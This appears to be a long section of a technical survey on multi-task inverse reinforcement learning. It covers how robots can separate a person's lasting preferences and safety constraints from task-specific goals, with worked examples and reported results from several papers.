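So the estimate θ̂ is the true shared preference plus the average task reward. Suppose the robot watches ten tasks, and nine of them give a reward of 1 for reaching the kitchen. Then θ̂ includes an extra 0.9 for reaching the kitchen, and the learner estimates the task-specific kitchen reward as 0.1 in those nine tasks and −0.9 in the tenth. The total rewards are still right in all ten tasks, so testing on them won't reveal the error. But in a new task where answering the doorbell is worth 0.5, a robot that adds this reward to θ̂ goes to the kitchen instead.

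What counts as lasting therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If only one of the ten tasks had been in the kitchen, θ̂ would have included 0.1 of the goal. With ten tasks that each have a different goal, θ̂ includes a tenth of each goal, and with a hundred it includes a hundredth, so it helps to watch varied tasks. But a goal that all the tasks share stays in θ̂ in full, however many tasks there are.

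### Pulling the rewards together

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this squared penalty with a soft-optimal model of behaviour. For each task, their learner looks for weights that make the demonstrations likely, and it pays a penalty for moving away from the mean across tasks:

$$\max_{\omega_i}\;\log P(\text{demonstrations}_i\mid\omega_i)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega_i-\bar\omega\|^2.$$

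The mean isn't known in advance, so the learner repeatedly recalculates it from its current estimates. A task's weights stay near the mean when it has few demonstrations and depend mostly on the data when it has many. The published objective mistakenly has a plus sign before the penalty, but the gradient has the right sign.

They tested this on a 9 × 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three reward functions gave the same values to dirt, grass and lava. Silver was also valuable under reward A, gold under reward B, and both under the third. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations for each of two rewards and a handful for the third. It found a near-optimal policy for the third after two demonstrations in all five runs, while a learner without demonstrations from the other tasks needed at least 50 even in its best run. Fitting a single reward to all the demonstrations never produced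 a positive total under A or B.

The result with no demonstrations of the third task is the most relevant to a lasting preference, because the learner then has only what it carried over from the other two. Every method failed this test on A and B. The averaging formula may explain why. Counting liking something as 1 and indifference as 0, when A is the third task, the average of the other two rewards is 1 for gold and 0.5 for silver, whereas A's own reward is 0 for gold and 1 for silver. The average is right about lava, but with only two other tasks it also includes a lot of their goals.

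Other penalties can replace the squared one. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, by Li and Burdick, fits a baseline reward and a reward for each task, assuming that people change their inherent reward as little as possible to complete a task. Of the four penalties they tried, the Huber loss did best. It is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear beyond that, so one large difference has less influence.

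This changes what the baseline absorbs. Suppose a goal is worth 10 in the tasks that have it and 0 in the others:

| Tasks with the goal | Baseline with squared penalty | Baseline with Huber penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 9 of 10 | 9 | 9.89 |

With the Huber penalty, the baseline includes almost none of a goal that is rare across the tasks and almost all of one that is common. This probably helped in Li and Burdick's main test, in which an agent crossed hilly terrain to a different destination in every task. The terrain affected the reward in the same way throughout, and each destination was rare. Sharing a baseline across tasks made the learned task rewards considerably more accurate, but Li and Burdick did not measure the accuracy of the baseline itself.

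Li and Burdick also applied the method to six patients with spinal cord injuries. A physician told each seated patient which way to move, and a force plate recorded the patient's centre of pressure. The model had 80,000 states. They report 100 correlations between a learned reward and the ideal reward for the instruction. None reaches 0.5, and 41 are negative. A patient's real reward may differ from the ideal because some movements are difficult or painful. A clinician would like to know about these differences, but the study had no independent measure of them.

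### Learning how much rewards vary

An average doesn't show how much each weight varies across tasks. In the example with ten tasks, the kitchen reward has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while a dislike of raising an arm might have a weight of −2 in every task. A learner that tracked both the mean and the standard deviation could infer that the kitchen reward depends on the task. If all ten tasks were in the kitchen, however, it would wrongly infer that the reward is task-independent.

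Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf provide a general way to do this. They treat each task's reward as a random draw from a prior that the learner doesn't know, and they put a second distribution, a hyperprior, over what that prior might be. In its simplest form, the learner

1. draws a candidate prior from the hyperprior,
2. draws from it a reward for each task and a number for how consistently the demonstrator chooses good actions,
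3. calculates how likely these make the observed demonstrations, and
4. repeats this many times, giving more weight to candidates that explain the demonstrations better.

They thought the consistency number was hard to justify, so they also built a second model that starts from the policies that fit a demonstration. The designer specifies how far from optimal the demonstrator is likely to be. If this is within ε, then for each policy, every reward under which it loses less than ε is a candidate. The second model used samples much more efficiently when demonstrations were long.

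In randomly generated environments with one 50-step demonstration per task, the advantage of the multitask model grew with the number of tasks, while a model that assumed one common reward slowly got worse. Predictions were best when the distribution of rewards was known, but that is different from knowing which preferences last across tasks. The experiments used Dirichlet distributions, in which each state gets a share of a fixed total reward and one number controls how much all the shares vary. With a lasting preference, one state's share would stay the same while others change with every task, and such a prior can't represent this. The framework allows other priors, but Gleave and Habryka note that the calculation is intractable even for finite environments of moderate size.

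### When nobody labels the tasks

So far, the learner has known which demonstrations belong to the same task. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, dropped this requirement. Their learner sorts the demonstrations into K clusters and infers a reward for each cluster, alternating between two steps. First, it calculates the probability that demonstration i belongs to cluster j:

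$$z_{ij}=\frac{\rho_j\prod_{t}\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{l}\rho_l\prod_{t}\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here ρⱼ is cluster j's share of all demonstrations and πⱼ is the policy that its current reward implies. The algorithm then infers each cluster's reward again, weighting each demonstration by z, and updates the shares.

Suppose two clusters are equally common, and one cluster's policy picks the low counter 88% of the time while the other's picks it half the time. If a demonstration contains one choice of counter and it is the low one, the demonstration belongs to the first cluster with probability 0.64. If it contains five choices and all are the low counter, the probability is 0.94.

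In a test on a small grid with puddles, five demonstrations came from someone who avoided the puddles and seven from someone who ignored them. The learner allowed for five clusters and found two distinct policies; the other three were copies of these. It assigned the clear cases correctly and gave an ambiguous path a 0.3 probability of coming from the puddle-avoider.

A second test used a driving simulator in which a person imitated four styles. The "safe" driver avoided collisions and stayed on the road, the "student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and the other two drivers hit every car, one of them without leaving the road. To drive like a new demonstrator, the learner averages the cluster rewards, weighted by how likely each one is given the new demonstration. This worked better than learning from the new demonstration alone or treating all the drivers as one. Averaging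 can be dangerous, though, because a learner that assigns equal probability to a driver valuing a collision at −1 and at +1 will be indifferent to collisions.

The four styles combine two concerns, collisions and leaving the road, but the clustering treats them as four unrelated rewards. With ten concerns that a person may or may not have, clustering could require 1,024 clusters, while a model with one weight per concern needs ten weights. For the person with the sore shoulder, clustering might separate cooking, tidying and stretching, and give each cluster its own weight for a raised arm. Someone would then have to extract what the three rewards share, which is the original problem with known task labels.

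Later work mostly deals with the number of clusters. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer it from the data using a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new cluster. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the usual order by clustering the demonstrations before inferring any rewards. A neural network places similar demonstrations close together, a graph algorithm finds the clusters, and the learner then infers a reward for each one. This did better than Ess-InfoGAIL, which needs the number of clusters in advance. It also makes errors easier to trace, because one can check the clusters before learning any rewards. But they define a cluster's reward to cover both the task and the strategy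 for doing it, so the method doesn't separate a person's goals from their lasting concerns.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) also starts from a few unlabelled demonstrations of different tasks, but the robot gets its new task as an instruction, such as "Prepare an apple". The instruction leaves several ways of doing the task open, so the robot searches the demonstrations for a preference that bears on that choice. It doesn't have to split every past reward, because it only needs the preference relevant to the new task. It still has to decide whether something the person did in earlier tasks was part of those tasks or reflected a preference.

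### Learning a good starting point

Around 2018, researchers began to approach the problem with meta-learning, which uses many tasks to make learning the next one faster. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network's initial parameters so that a few small updates on a new task's demonstrations would produce a good reward. Gleave and Habryka tried a similar approach with adversarial IRL, partly because averaging the parameters of neural networks makes little sense, since a small change in one parameter can alter the reward far more than a large change in another. Their version failed when the best route depended on which of two flags was the goal.

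The shared starting point isn't a lasting preference, and Xu and colleagues say explicitly that they weren't looking for one reward that works well for all tasks. A small calculation shows how different the two can be. Suppose two tasks call for a weight of 0 and a weight of 1. One correction removes 90% of the error in the first task, where the demonstrations are very informative, and 10% in the second. The single weight that fits both sets of demonstrations best is 0.1, because the first set says more. The best starting point is 0.9, because the first task will correct itself and the second won't. (This assumes squared errors, with each task counting in proportion to how informative its demonstrations are.)

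*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) instead trains one reward network with an extra input, a context variable that stands for the task. The learner infers this variable from a demonstration and needs no task labels or knowledge of the dynamics. According to *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the tasks in this family of methods have the same states and actions but may differ in starting states, dynamics and rewards. The tasks share a network, and any part of its output may change with the context. Extracting a lasting preference from the network would require choosing a context that represents "no task", which the training doesn't provide.

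### Many agents with a few things in common

The newest method, from Tran and colleagues in October 2026, treats N different agents in one environment as the "tasks". It is designed to predict how all the agents would behave if the environment changed. Each agent has visited only some of the states, so the method fills the gaps with data from the others.

Its main assumption concerns the agents' policies. For every state and action, take the logarithm of how likely an agent is to choose that action relative to a fixed reference action. These numbers are called logits. The method assumes that each agent's logits are a weighted sum of k shared basis functions φ:

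$$\Theta_i(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

Each agent has only k coefficients of its own, so data from other agents can fill gaps in what we know about it. For example, let k be 2, and suppose two agents with coefficients (1, 0) and (1, 1) have visited the high shelf, where their logits for some action are 0.5 and −1.5. The first logit implies that φ₁ is 0.5, and the second then implies that φ₂ is −2. An agent with coefficients (1, −1) must therefore have a logit of 2.5 for that action, even if it has never been near the shelf.

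If the two visitors had coefficients (1, 1) and (2, 2) instead, they would reveal only the sum φ₁ + φ₂, and the third agent's logit would remain unknown. So what counts is how varied the visitors to a state are. Tran and colleagues make this precise with a coverage number,

$$c_0=\inf_{\Delta}\;\frac{\sum_{i,s}d_{i,s}\,\|\Delta_{i,s}\|^2}{\sum_{i,s}\|\Delta_{i,s}\|^2},$$

where $d_{i,s}$ is the share of the data that comes from agent i in state s, and Δ ranges over the errors that are compatible with the low-rank structure. If some such error affects only combinations of agent and state that never occur in the data, c₀ is zero and no amount of data will reveal the error. Otherwise c₀ is positive, and the guaranteed error in the logits is inversely proportional to it. To test this, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the agents who contributed most to one direction in certain states.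 The error grew in that direction, but much less where they deleted equally many observations without aiming at it.

**From policies to rewards.** Tran and colleagues then recover the rewards with the formula of Cao and colleagues, which leaves the value of each state, V, free. Like Hao and colleagues, they fix V with a convention about the average reward in each state. In the experiments, the rewards of the available actions must average to zero, and the method assumes that every agent's true rewards do too. In the kitchen example from the beginning, this gives +1 for going to the counter and −1 for going to the shelf. These rewards are halfway between those that would reflect a sore shoulder and those that would reflect a recipe that needs the counter.

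Once the convention has fixed V, the reward is a linear function of the log-policy. One can therefore calculate the reward for each of the k basis functions and combine the results with the coefficients W, which takes k demanding calculations instead of N. However, logits aren't quite log-probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The correction that ensures this is different for every agent and isn't a weighted sum of the basis functions. The practical version of the method omits the correction, which causes an error whenever actions affect the next state. The guarantees cover only the exact version, which includes the correction. In 12 comparisons, the exact version was better in five, the practical version was better in five, and two showed no difference. The exact version took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long.

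The experiments used three simulations, in which agents drove on a motorway, collected coloured objects in a grid of four rooms, or chose from recommended items and grew tired of topics. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that an agent hadn't visited but others had, with 10,000 observed decisions per agent:

| Method | Driving | Four rooms | Recommendations |
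|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Four clusters | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| One cluster per agent | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Shared basis functions | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The advantage was greater with less data. With eight drivers and 100 decisions each, shared basis functions gave a correlation of 0.88, while separate learning gave about −0.1, so it tended to get the direction of the preferences wrong.

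Tran and colleagues tested transfer only in the recommendation simulation, where they made each user's favourite topic harder to find. For every additional 10 percentage points of time users spent in states they hadn't visited before, two methods that learn each user's reward separately lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return. The new method showed no clear loss.

Its running time grew as N^0.21, so going from 8 agents to 128 took about 1.8 times as long. At 128 agents, it was 13 times as fast as the comparable separate method in the driving simulation, 6 times as fast in the four rooms and 4 times as fast for recommendations. Adding a new agent requires only that agent's k coefficients, because the basis functions can stay the same.

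One could try the same method on one person's tasks in place of many agents, but it wouldn't say which part lasts. Suppose φ₀ is the lasting part, with a coefficient of 1 in every task, and φ₁ is a goal whose coefficient w varies. For any number c,

$$\phi_0+w_i\,\phi_1=(\phi_0+c\,\phi_1)+(w_i-c)\,\phi_1.$$

The right-hand side also has a part that is the same in every task, and it fits the data equally well. If w is 1 in nine tasks and 0 in the tenth, c = 0.9 minimizes the sum of the squares of the remaining coefficients, so the lasting part again includes the kitchen goal. The method still offers a way to learn from people who have each shown only a few of their preferences.

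### Learning from a room

A robot may have even less information when it is first switched on in someone's home, because it hasn't watched anyone do anything. But it can see how the owner has left the home, and *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes how to infer preferences from that alone. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. Nobody has told the robot to avoid it, but the vase is still standing, and Alice would probably have knocked it over by now if she didn't care about it.

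Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that Alice acted soft-optimally for T steps before the robot arrived. It looks for the reward weights that make the present state s₀ most likely, adding up all the histories τ that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta_A)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta_A).$$

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who does care never breaks it. The vase would have only a 4% chance of surviving 30 days with the careless person. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to Alice caring and not caring, finding the vase intact after 30 days raises the probability that she cares to 96%.

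The inference depends on what the person could easily have done. If the vase stands in a corner that Alice rarely passes, and the daily chance of an accident is 0.1%, the vase would probably survive whether or not she cares about it, so seeing it intact raises the probability that she cares to only 51%. Shah and Krasheninnikov found this limitation in one of their test rooms. The inference also depends on the assumed length of the past. With 3 days instead of 30, an intact vase in the busy spot would raise the probability to only 58%.

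The algorithm can also infer what a person actively wants. For example, a basket of apples beside a tree suggests that someone likes to harvest them, because apples don't get into baskets on their own. However, the robot has to know the environment's dynamics to simulate the past, and the experiments used only small grids with known features.

To act, the robot adds the inferred reward to the goal it has been given:

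$$\theta_A+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

The designer chooses λ, which acts as a task weight. The two rewards can conflict. For example, if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward won't favour tidiness, even if she has just asked the robot to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe the sum of the rewards as a simple heuristic, and would prefer the robot to ask Alice when the two conflict.

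The inferred reward also includes whatever Alice was doing before the robot arrived. If she was on her way to a black door, the robot may go to that door even though she wants it at the purple one. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest splitting θ_A into Alice's own task and what she wants to leave unchanged. They propose learning the second part either from several people with different tasks or from one person whose tasks change over time. The mix of tasks would matter here too, since if the owners of all the rooms had just been cooking, cooking would look like part of what everyone wants to preserve. They also suggest assuming that what people want unchanged takes the form of constraints, and learning those separately.

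## What if the shared preference is a rule the person never breaks?

So far, the shared preference has been a reward term, which a large enough task reward can outweigh. Someone who loses 3 units of reward by raising an arm will still raise it for a task worth 4. Similarly, a kitchen robot should save electricity, but it may still run the oven to cook dinner. Other preferences are rules that no task reward can outweigh. The robot should never break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The plate example comes from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023). In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) point out that an autonomous car must avoid collisions altogether, and that penalizing them isn't enough.

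A rule the person never breaks is a constraint, and inverse constraint learning infers it from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem under the name in its title. In most of this work, the learner knows the task rewards, as in repeated IRL.

### Why a rule isn't a price

Write J(π, f) for the expected total of f under a policy π. The person earns as much task reward R as possible while keeping the total of a cost c within a limit δ:

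$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le\delta.$$

For the plates, c counts breakages and δ is 0. The usual way to solve such a problem is through its Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J(\pi,R)-\lambda\big(J(\pi,c)-\delta\big).$$

With λ fixed, the person maximises R − λc. This has the form θ + R, with θ = −λc, but the right λ depends on the task.

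Suppose a family allows its robot to vacuum for at most 10% of the evening. Vacuuming all evening would add 2 to the task reward on an ordinary day and 5 before a party, so the robot should use its full 10% on both days. A penalty on vacuuming would produce this behaviour only if it were exactly 2 on the ordinary day and 5 before the party, because the robot would then gain nothing by vacuuming more or less. With a penalty of 3 on both days, the robot would not vacuum at all on the ordinary day and would vacuum all evening before the party.

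An absolute ban is easier to imitate with a penalty, because any penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule will work. Suppose rushing breaks a plate but gains 2 on one evening and 5 on another. A penalty of 10 for breaking a plate is enough to prevent rushing on both evenings, but not on an evening when rushing gains 12.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, with an entropy bonus, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained problem whose reward includes the constraint's multiplier. Ordinary IRL can recover that combined reward, but the multiplier is specific to one task.

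### What a detour reveals

The basic inference is that if the person could have earned more by behaving differently and didn't, the better-paid behaviour is probably forbidden.

Someone walks across a 3 × 3 grid of floor tiles, from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side, moving one tile up, down, left or right with each step. The straight path through the centre takes two steps, but they go along the top row, which takes four. If they wanted the shortest permitted path, the centre tile must be off limits.

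The person's route doesn't show whether the three bottom tiles are forbidden. A route along the bottom would also have taken four steps, so the person had no particular reason to use it. Each of these tiles could be forbidden or allowed, which leaves eight possible rules.

A learner that picks the rule that makes the demonstration most likely will forbid the bottom route anyway. Ignoring longer routes, the person takes the top route about half the time if both four-step routes are allowed and always takes it if the bottom is forbidden, so forbidding the bottom doubles the probability of the demonstration. The same happens with any alternative the person didn't use. Kim and colleagues note that, for this reason, earlier methods often forbid everything the person didn't do.

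A second task solves the problem here. The person walks along the bottom row from the left corner to the right, which shows that all three doubtful tiles are safe and leaves only the centre forbidden.

### Looking for cheaper routes

Chou and colleagues turned this inference into an algorithm. The learner knows the dynamics, and for each task it knows the cost that the person minimises, the start and the goal. It then works as follows:

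1. For each demonstration, sample other trajectories that reach the same goal at a lower cost. The sampler changes a trajectory by a random amount in a random direction, such that the result is still cheaper and physically possible, and repeats this many times.
2. Divide the space into cells z, and let O(z) be 1 if a cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
3. Use an integer programme to find values that fit all the trajectories:

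$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}}O(z)\ge1.$$

Many assignments of safe and unsafe labels to cells may fit the demonstrations. To check whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the learner assumes it is safe and looks for an assignment that still fits. If there is none, the cell must be unsafe.

A long trajectory is weak evidence because any of its cells could be the unsafe one, so the sampler also keeps most of a demonstration fixed and changes a short stretch. If it changes a single point and the result scores better on the task objective, the new point must be unsafe.

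In one example, the forbidden area is a U-shape in a 5 × 5 grid. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. The table shows how many remain:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrations | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using cheaper trajectories as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further task could separate the last three sets, because they differ in two cells and no lower-cost path goes through only one of those cells.

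In general, if the person moves at most Δx in each step, the learner can only be certain about unsafe states within Δx of the edge of the unsafe area. For example, a person walking to the middle of a pond has to cross its edge, so they could be staying away only because the edge is unsafe. This doesn't matter for a robot that takes equally small steps, but a drone that can land in the middle would need more information.

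The inference relies on people choosing the permitted route that minimizes an objective, but they rarely do this exactly. For drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated routes with an objective value below 90% of the demonstrated route's as certainly unsafe, and those between 90% and 100% as possibly unsafe. The learned map had a larger error than in their other experiments.

### One rule for many tasks

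Sampling whole trajectories becomes impractical for a robot with many joints and tasks lasting a thousand steps. Kim and colleagues replace it with reinforcement learning, in which the learner finds high-reward behaviour by trial and error. They assume K tasks with known rewards that share the same dynamics and the same rule. The learner cannot choose the tasks or ask for corrections.

1. Start with a class of candidate constraints, and keep only those that the demonstrations satisfy in every task.
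2. For the current candidate c, train a policy for each task that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost at or below zero.
3. Choose the next candidate to be the one that charges the learner's policies most compared with the person's, summed over all tasks and all rounds so far. A regularisation term keeps the choice from changing too abruptly.
4. Repeat, and keep the candidate that does best on validation data.

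In step 2, the learner trains on Rₖ − λₖc and raises λₖ whenever the policy goes over the limit. Each task therefore has its own multiplier. As a formula, with $\pi_k^E$ for the person's policy in task k, the whole procedure looks for a solution of

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k^E,\,R_k-\lambda_kc)-J(\pi_k,\,R_k-\lambda_kc)\Big].$$

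In the 3 × 3 grid, suppose the first candidate forbids nothing. The learner walks straight through the centre, but the person doesn't, so the next candidate penalizes the centre. The learner then takes either the top or the bottom route. A penalty on the bottom would now also apply to the person's path in the second task, so the learner has no reason to forbid the bottom.

Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. They assume that the person obeys the rule on average and that every candidate constraint leaves at least one permitted policy. The person doesn't have to perform the tasks optimally. With enough tasks, there is a high probability that one of the candidates leads to policies with

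$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,c^\star)-J(\pi^E,c^\star)\big]\le(\bar\epsilon+3\epsilon)T,\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,R)-J(\pi^E,R)\big]\ge-2\epsilon T.$$

Here c* is the true constraint, T is the number of steps in a task, and the costs and rewards at each step lie between −1 and 1. The error ε̄ shrinks with more rounds, and ε shrinks with more tasks.

For 1,000 candidate constraints, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the inequality used in the proof requires about 8,500 tasks. Even then, the policies' cost may exceed the person's by 15% of T. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, which is weak for a rule that nobody should ever break, since a robot could satisfy it and still smash plates when setting the table for a wedding.

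### When the demonstrations determine the rule

If there are finitely many states and actions, the total cost of a policy is the dot product of c and the policy's occupancies, here with one entry for each state-action pair. Policies that only just obey the rule lie on a flat surface perpendicular to c. Identifying that surface takes as many points as the space has dimensions, so Kim and colleagues ask for one demonstrated policy per state-action pair. With 100 states and five actions, that means 500 tasks. In each task, the person must earn as much as the rule allows, and must have been able to earn more by breaking it. No demonstrated policy may be a mixture of the others.

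Even then, the learner could at best recover c up to scale and potential shaping, as with rewards, unless it knew something about the form of c.

Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery of the constraint as the wrong goal for realistic problems. A robot needs the constraint to be right only where its tasks might otherwise lead it.

### Tests on a simulated ant

They tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant". In two single-task experiments, the ant earned reward for moving forward, subject to either a speed limit or a boundary line it wasn't allowed to cross. The demonstrations were 20 runs by a policy trained with the true rule. The learner knew which quantity the rule concerned and had to find the limit. The table shows averages over three runs:

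| Rule | Method | Error in the learned constraint | Reward lost compared with the expert | Extra violation compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Kim and colleagues, 1 round | 0.052 | 569 | −270 |
| Boundary | Kim and colleagues, 10 rounds | 0.000 | −72 | −134 |
| Boundary | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | 385 | 1,958 |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues, 1 round | 0.249 | 12 | 244 |
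| Speed | Kim and colleagues, 10 rounds | 0.006 | −47 | 22 |
| Speed | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.246 | −28 | 135 |

After ten rounds, the learner earned more than the expert under both rules. It was safer than the expert at the boundary but broke the speed limit slightly more.

Kim and colleagues' comparison with the older method mainly shows that repeating the rounds helps. They replaced the older method's trajectory sampling with reinforcement learning and its integer programme with a regression, so they were testing something close to a single-round version of their own method.

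With random noise added to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the rule exactly. It still found policies that earned more reward than the noisy expert and were about as safe.

The multi-task experiment used a maze whose walls the ant could walk through, but each step inside a wall counted as one violation. The ten tasks had different goals along the right-hand side, and the learner had to infer the walls from demonstrations of all ten. After one round, its policies matched the expert's reward and violations, and after more rounds it had recovered most of the maze.

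With a single task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each of the ten tasks and then averaging them or taking the maximum didn't work either. Pooling the data matters because a route from one task can show that a wall inferred from another isn't there. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the learned walls would help with a goal left out of training. The learner also mostly had to solve a flat maze, because it was given a route planner and ready-made walking controllers.

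### Staying within what people have shown to be safe

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that learns safety constraints without needing the task rewards. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of known features and that all demonstrations are safe.

Suppose one driver has feature expectations of 4 for speeding and 2 for tailgating, and another has 1 and 6. The learner doesn't know the limits, but both drivers respect them. A policy with 2.5 and 4 is halfway between the two, so each of its costs is the average of two permitted costs and must be permitted too. The same is true of any mixture. CoCoRL therefore treats a policy as safe if its feature expectations are a mixture of demonstrated ones. For a new task, it looks for the best of these safe policies.

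Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside this set, some limits would fit all the demonstrations but forbid that policy. However, the learner may need many demonstrations before the set is large enough to be useful. If the true safe set has 100 corners, their theorem guarantees a 95% chance of losing no reward on a new task after about 15,200 demonstrations.

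Kim and colleagues object that such a learner only replays what experts have done and may do very badly on a new task. The objection is fair if the new reward depends on the same features as the rules, because the best mixture is then always one of the demonstrations. Otherwise it is overstated, because CoCoRL restricts the feature expectations but still lets the robot move in new ways.

In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues used CoCoRL to infer the rules from cars turning left or right at a junction, then to find a policy for going straight on. The resulting policies were safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned a high reward. When the optimiser couldn't find a permitted policy, the car waited in front of the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. Choosing the best demonstrated policy instead worked much worse for the new task, and was unsafe when other drivers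 were more aggressive than in the demonstrations.

Methods that inferred a reward penalty usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. They broke the rules more often when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. In grid worlds, even a version given the true task rewards didn't learn safe policies.

### Can one penalty work for every task?

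Lindner and colleagues also prove that a single shared penalty sometimes can't reproduce a rule. Their example has one state and two actions. The rules allow each action at most half the time, so the person has to choose each exactly half the time.

In the first task, both actions earn 1, so the half-and-half policy is optimal only if the penalty is the same for both actions. In the second task, the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1, so the penalty has to be 1 higher for the second action. No penalty meets both requirements.

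Kim and colleagues reply that their method scales the learned constraint separately for each task. This solves the example, because the constraint can penalize the second action by 1, with a multiplier of 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. But if there were a third task in which the first action earned 1 and the second earned nothing, the multiplier would have to be −1, which isn't allowed. There are two rules here, and their method learns only one constraint.

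The right multiplier isn't always enough either. It makes the two actions equally good under the penalised reward, so always choosing the same one is also optimal, although it breaks a rule. Kim and colleagues' algorithm can avoid this by mixing the policies from different stages of training.

These problems arise with rules that set a budget. If the rule is a complete ban, such as never breaking a plate, then for any fixed list of tasks, a single large enough penalty works for all of them, as long as each task can be done without breaking the rule.

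### Shared rules and personal tastes

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers both the rules and the rewards from demonstrations that aren't labelled by who produced them. Its method, MOCI, assumes that there are K types of people who have different preferences but all obey the same rules. It alternates between sorting the demonstrations into types and updating each type's reward weights, much like the clustering method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. In each round, it also forbids states that nobody visited, starting with the one whose prohibition would make all the demonstrations most likely and stopping when the improvement falls below a threshold.

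In the main test, one type of person liked walking on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI recovered both preferences and the rule against entering water from ten unlabelled routes from each type of person.

MOCI also marked some ordinary tiles as forbidden because nobody had visited them. As in the 3 × 3 grid, forbidding an unvisited tile can never make the observed routes less likely, so only the threshold stops the learner from forbidding every unvisited tile. On average over 50 sets of demonstrations, MOCI found 96% of the forbidden tiles, and 87% of the tiles it marked as forbidden were correct.

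On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's squared error in the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that don't separate types of people. The separation probably explains little of this advantage. With K set to 1, so that everyone had the same preferences, MOCI's error was still 0.027, compared with 0.023 for K = 2, and results varied between sets of demonstrations by far more than this difference.

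One could use the same algorithm for a single person by treating each task as a type. The learner would then need only the number of tasks, the features and the dynamics, not task labels or task rewards. Shah and colleagues tested it only on people with the same destination but different tastes. Their method also can't represent a rule that people occasionally break.

### Moving a rule to another body

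A learned rule may forbid more than the person had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who has to avoid a tree. A careful driver avoids both hitting the tree and getting into any position from which hitting it is inevitable. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the rule forbids only the crash or these positions too. Qadri and colleagues prove that, with ideal data and a perfect solver, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube.

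This set depends on the dynamics. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it can slow by 5 metres per second every second, but only 5 metres if it can brake twice as hard. A rule learned from the first car would make the second one start braking too early.

The researchers tested this by running Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 navigation tasks around a round obstacle. The learned constraints resembled the tubes they had computed directly, and the constraint for the less agile vehicle was larger. Earlier studies mostly used agile robots, for which the two sets are nearly the same, so the difference was easy to miss.

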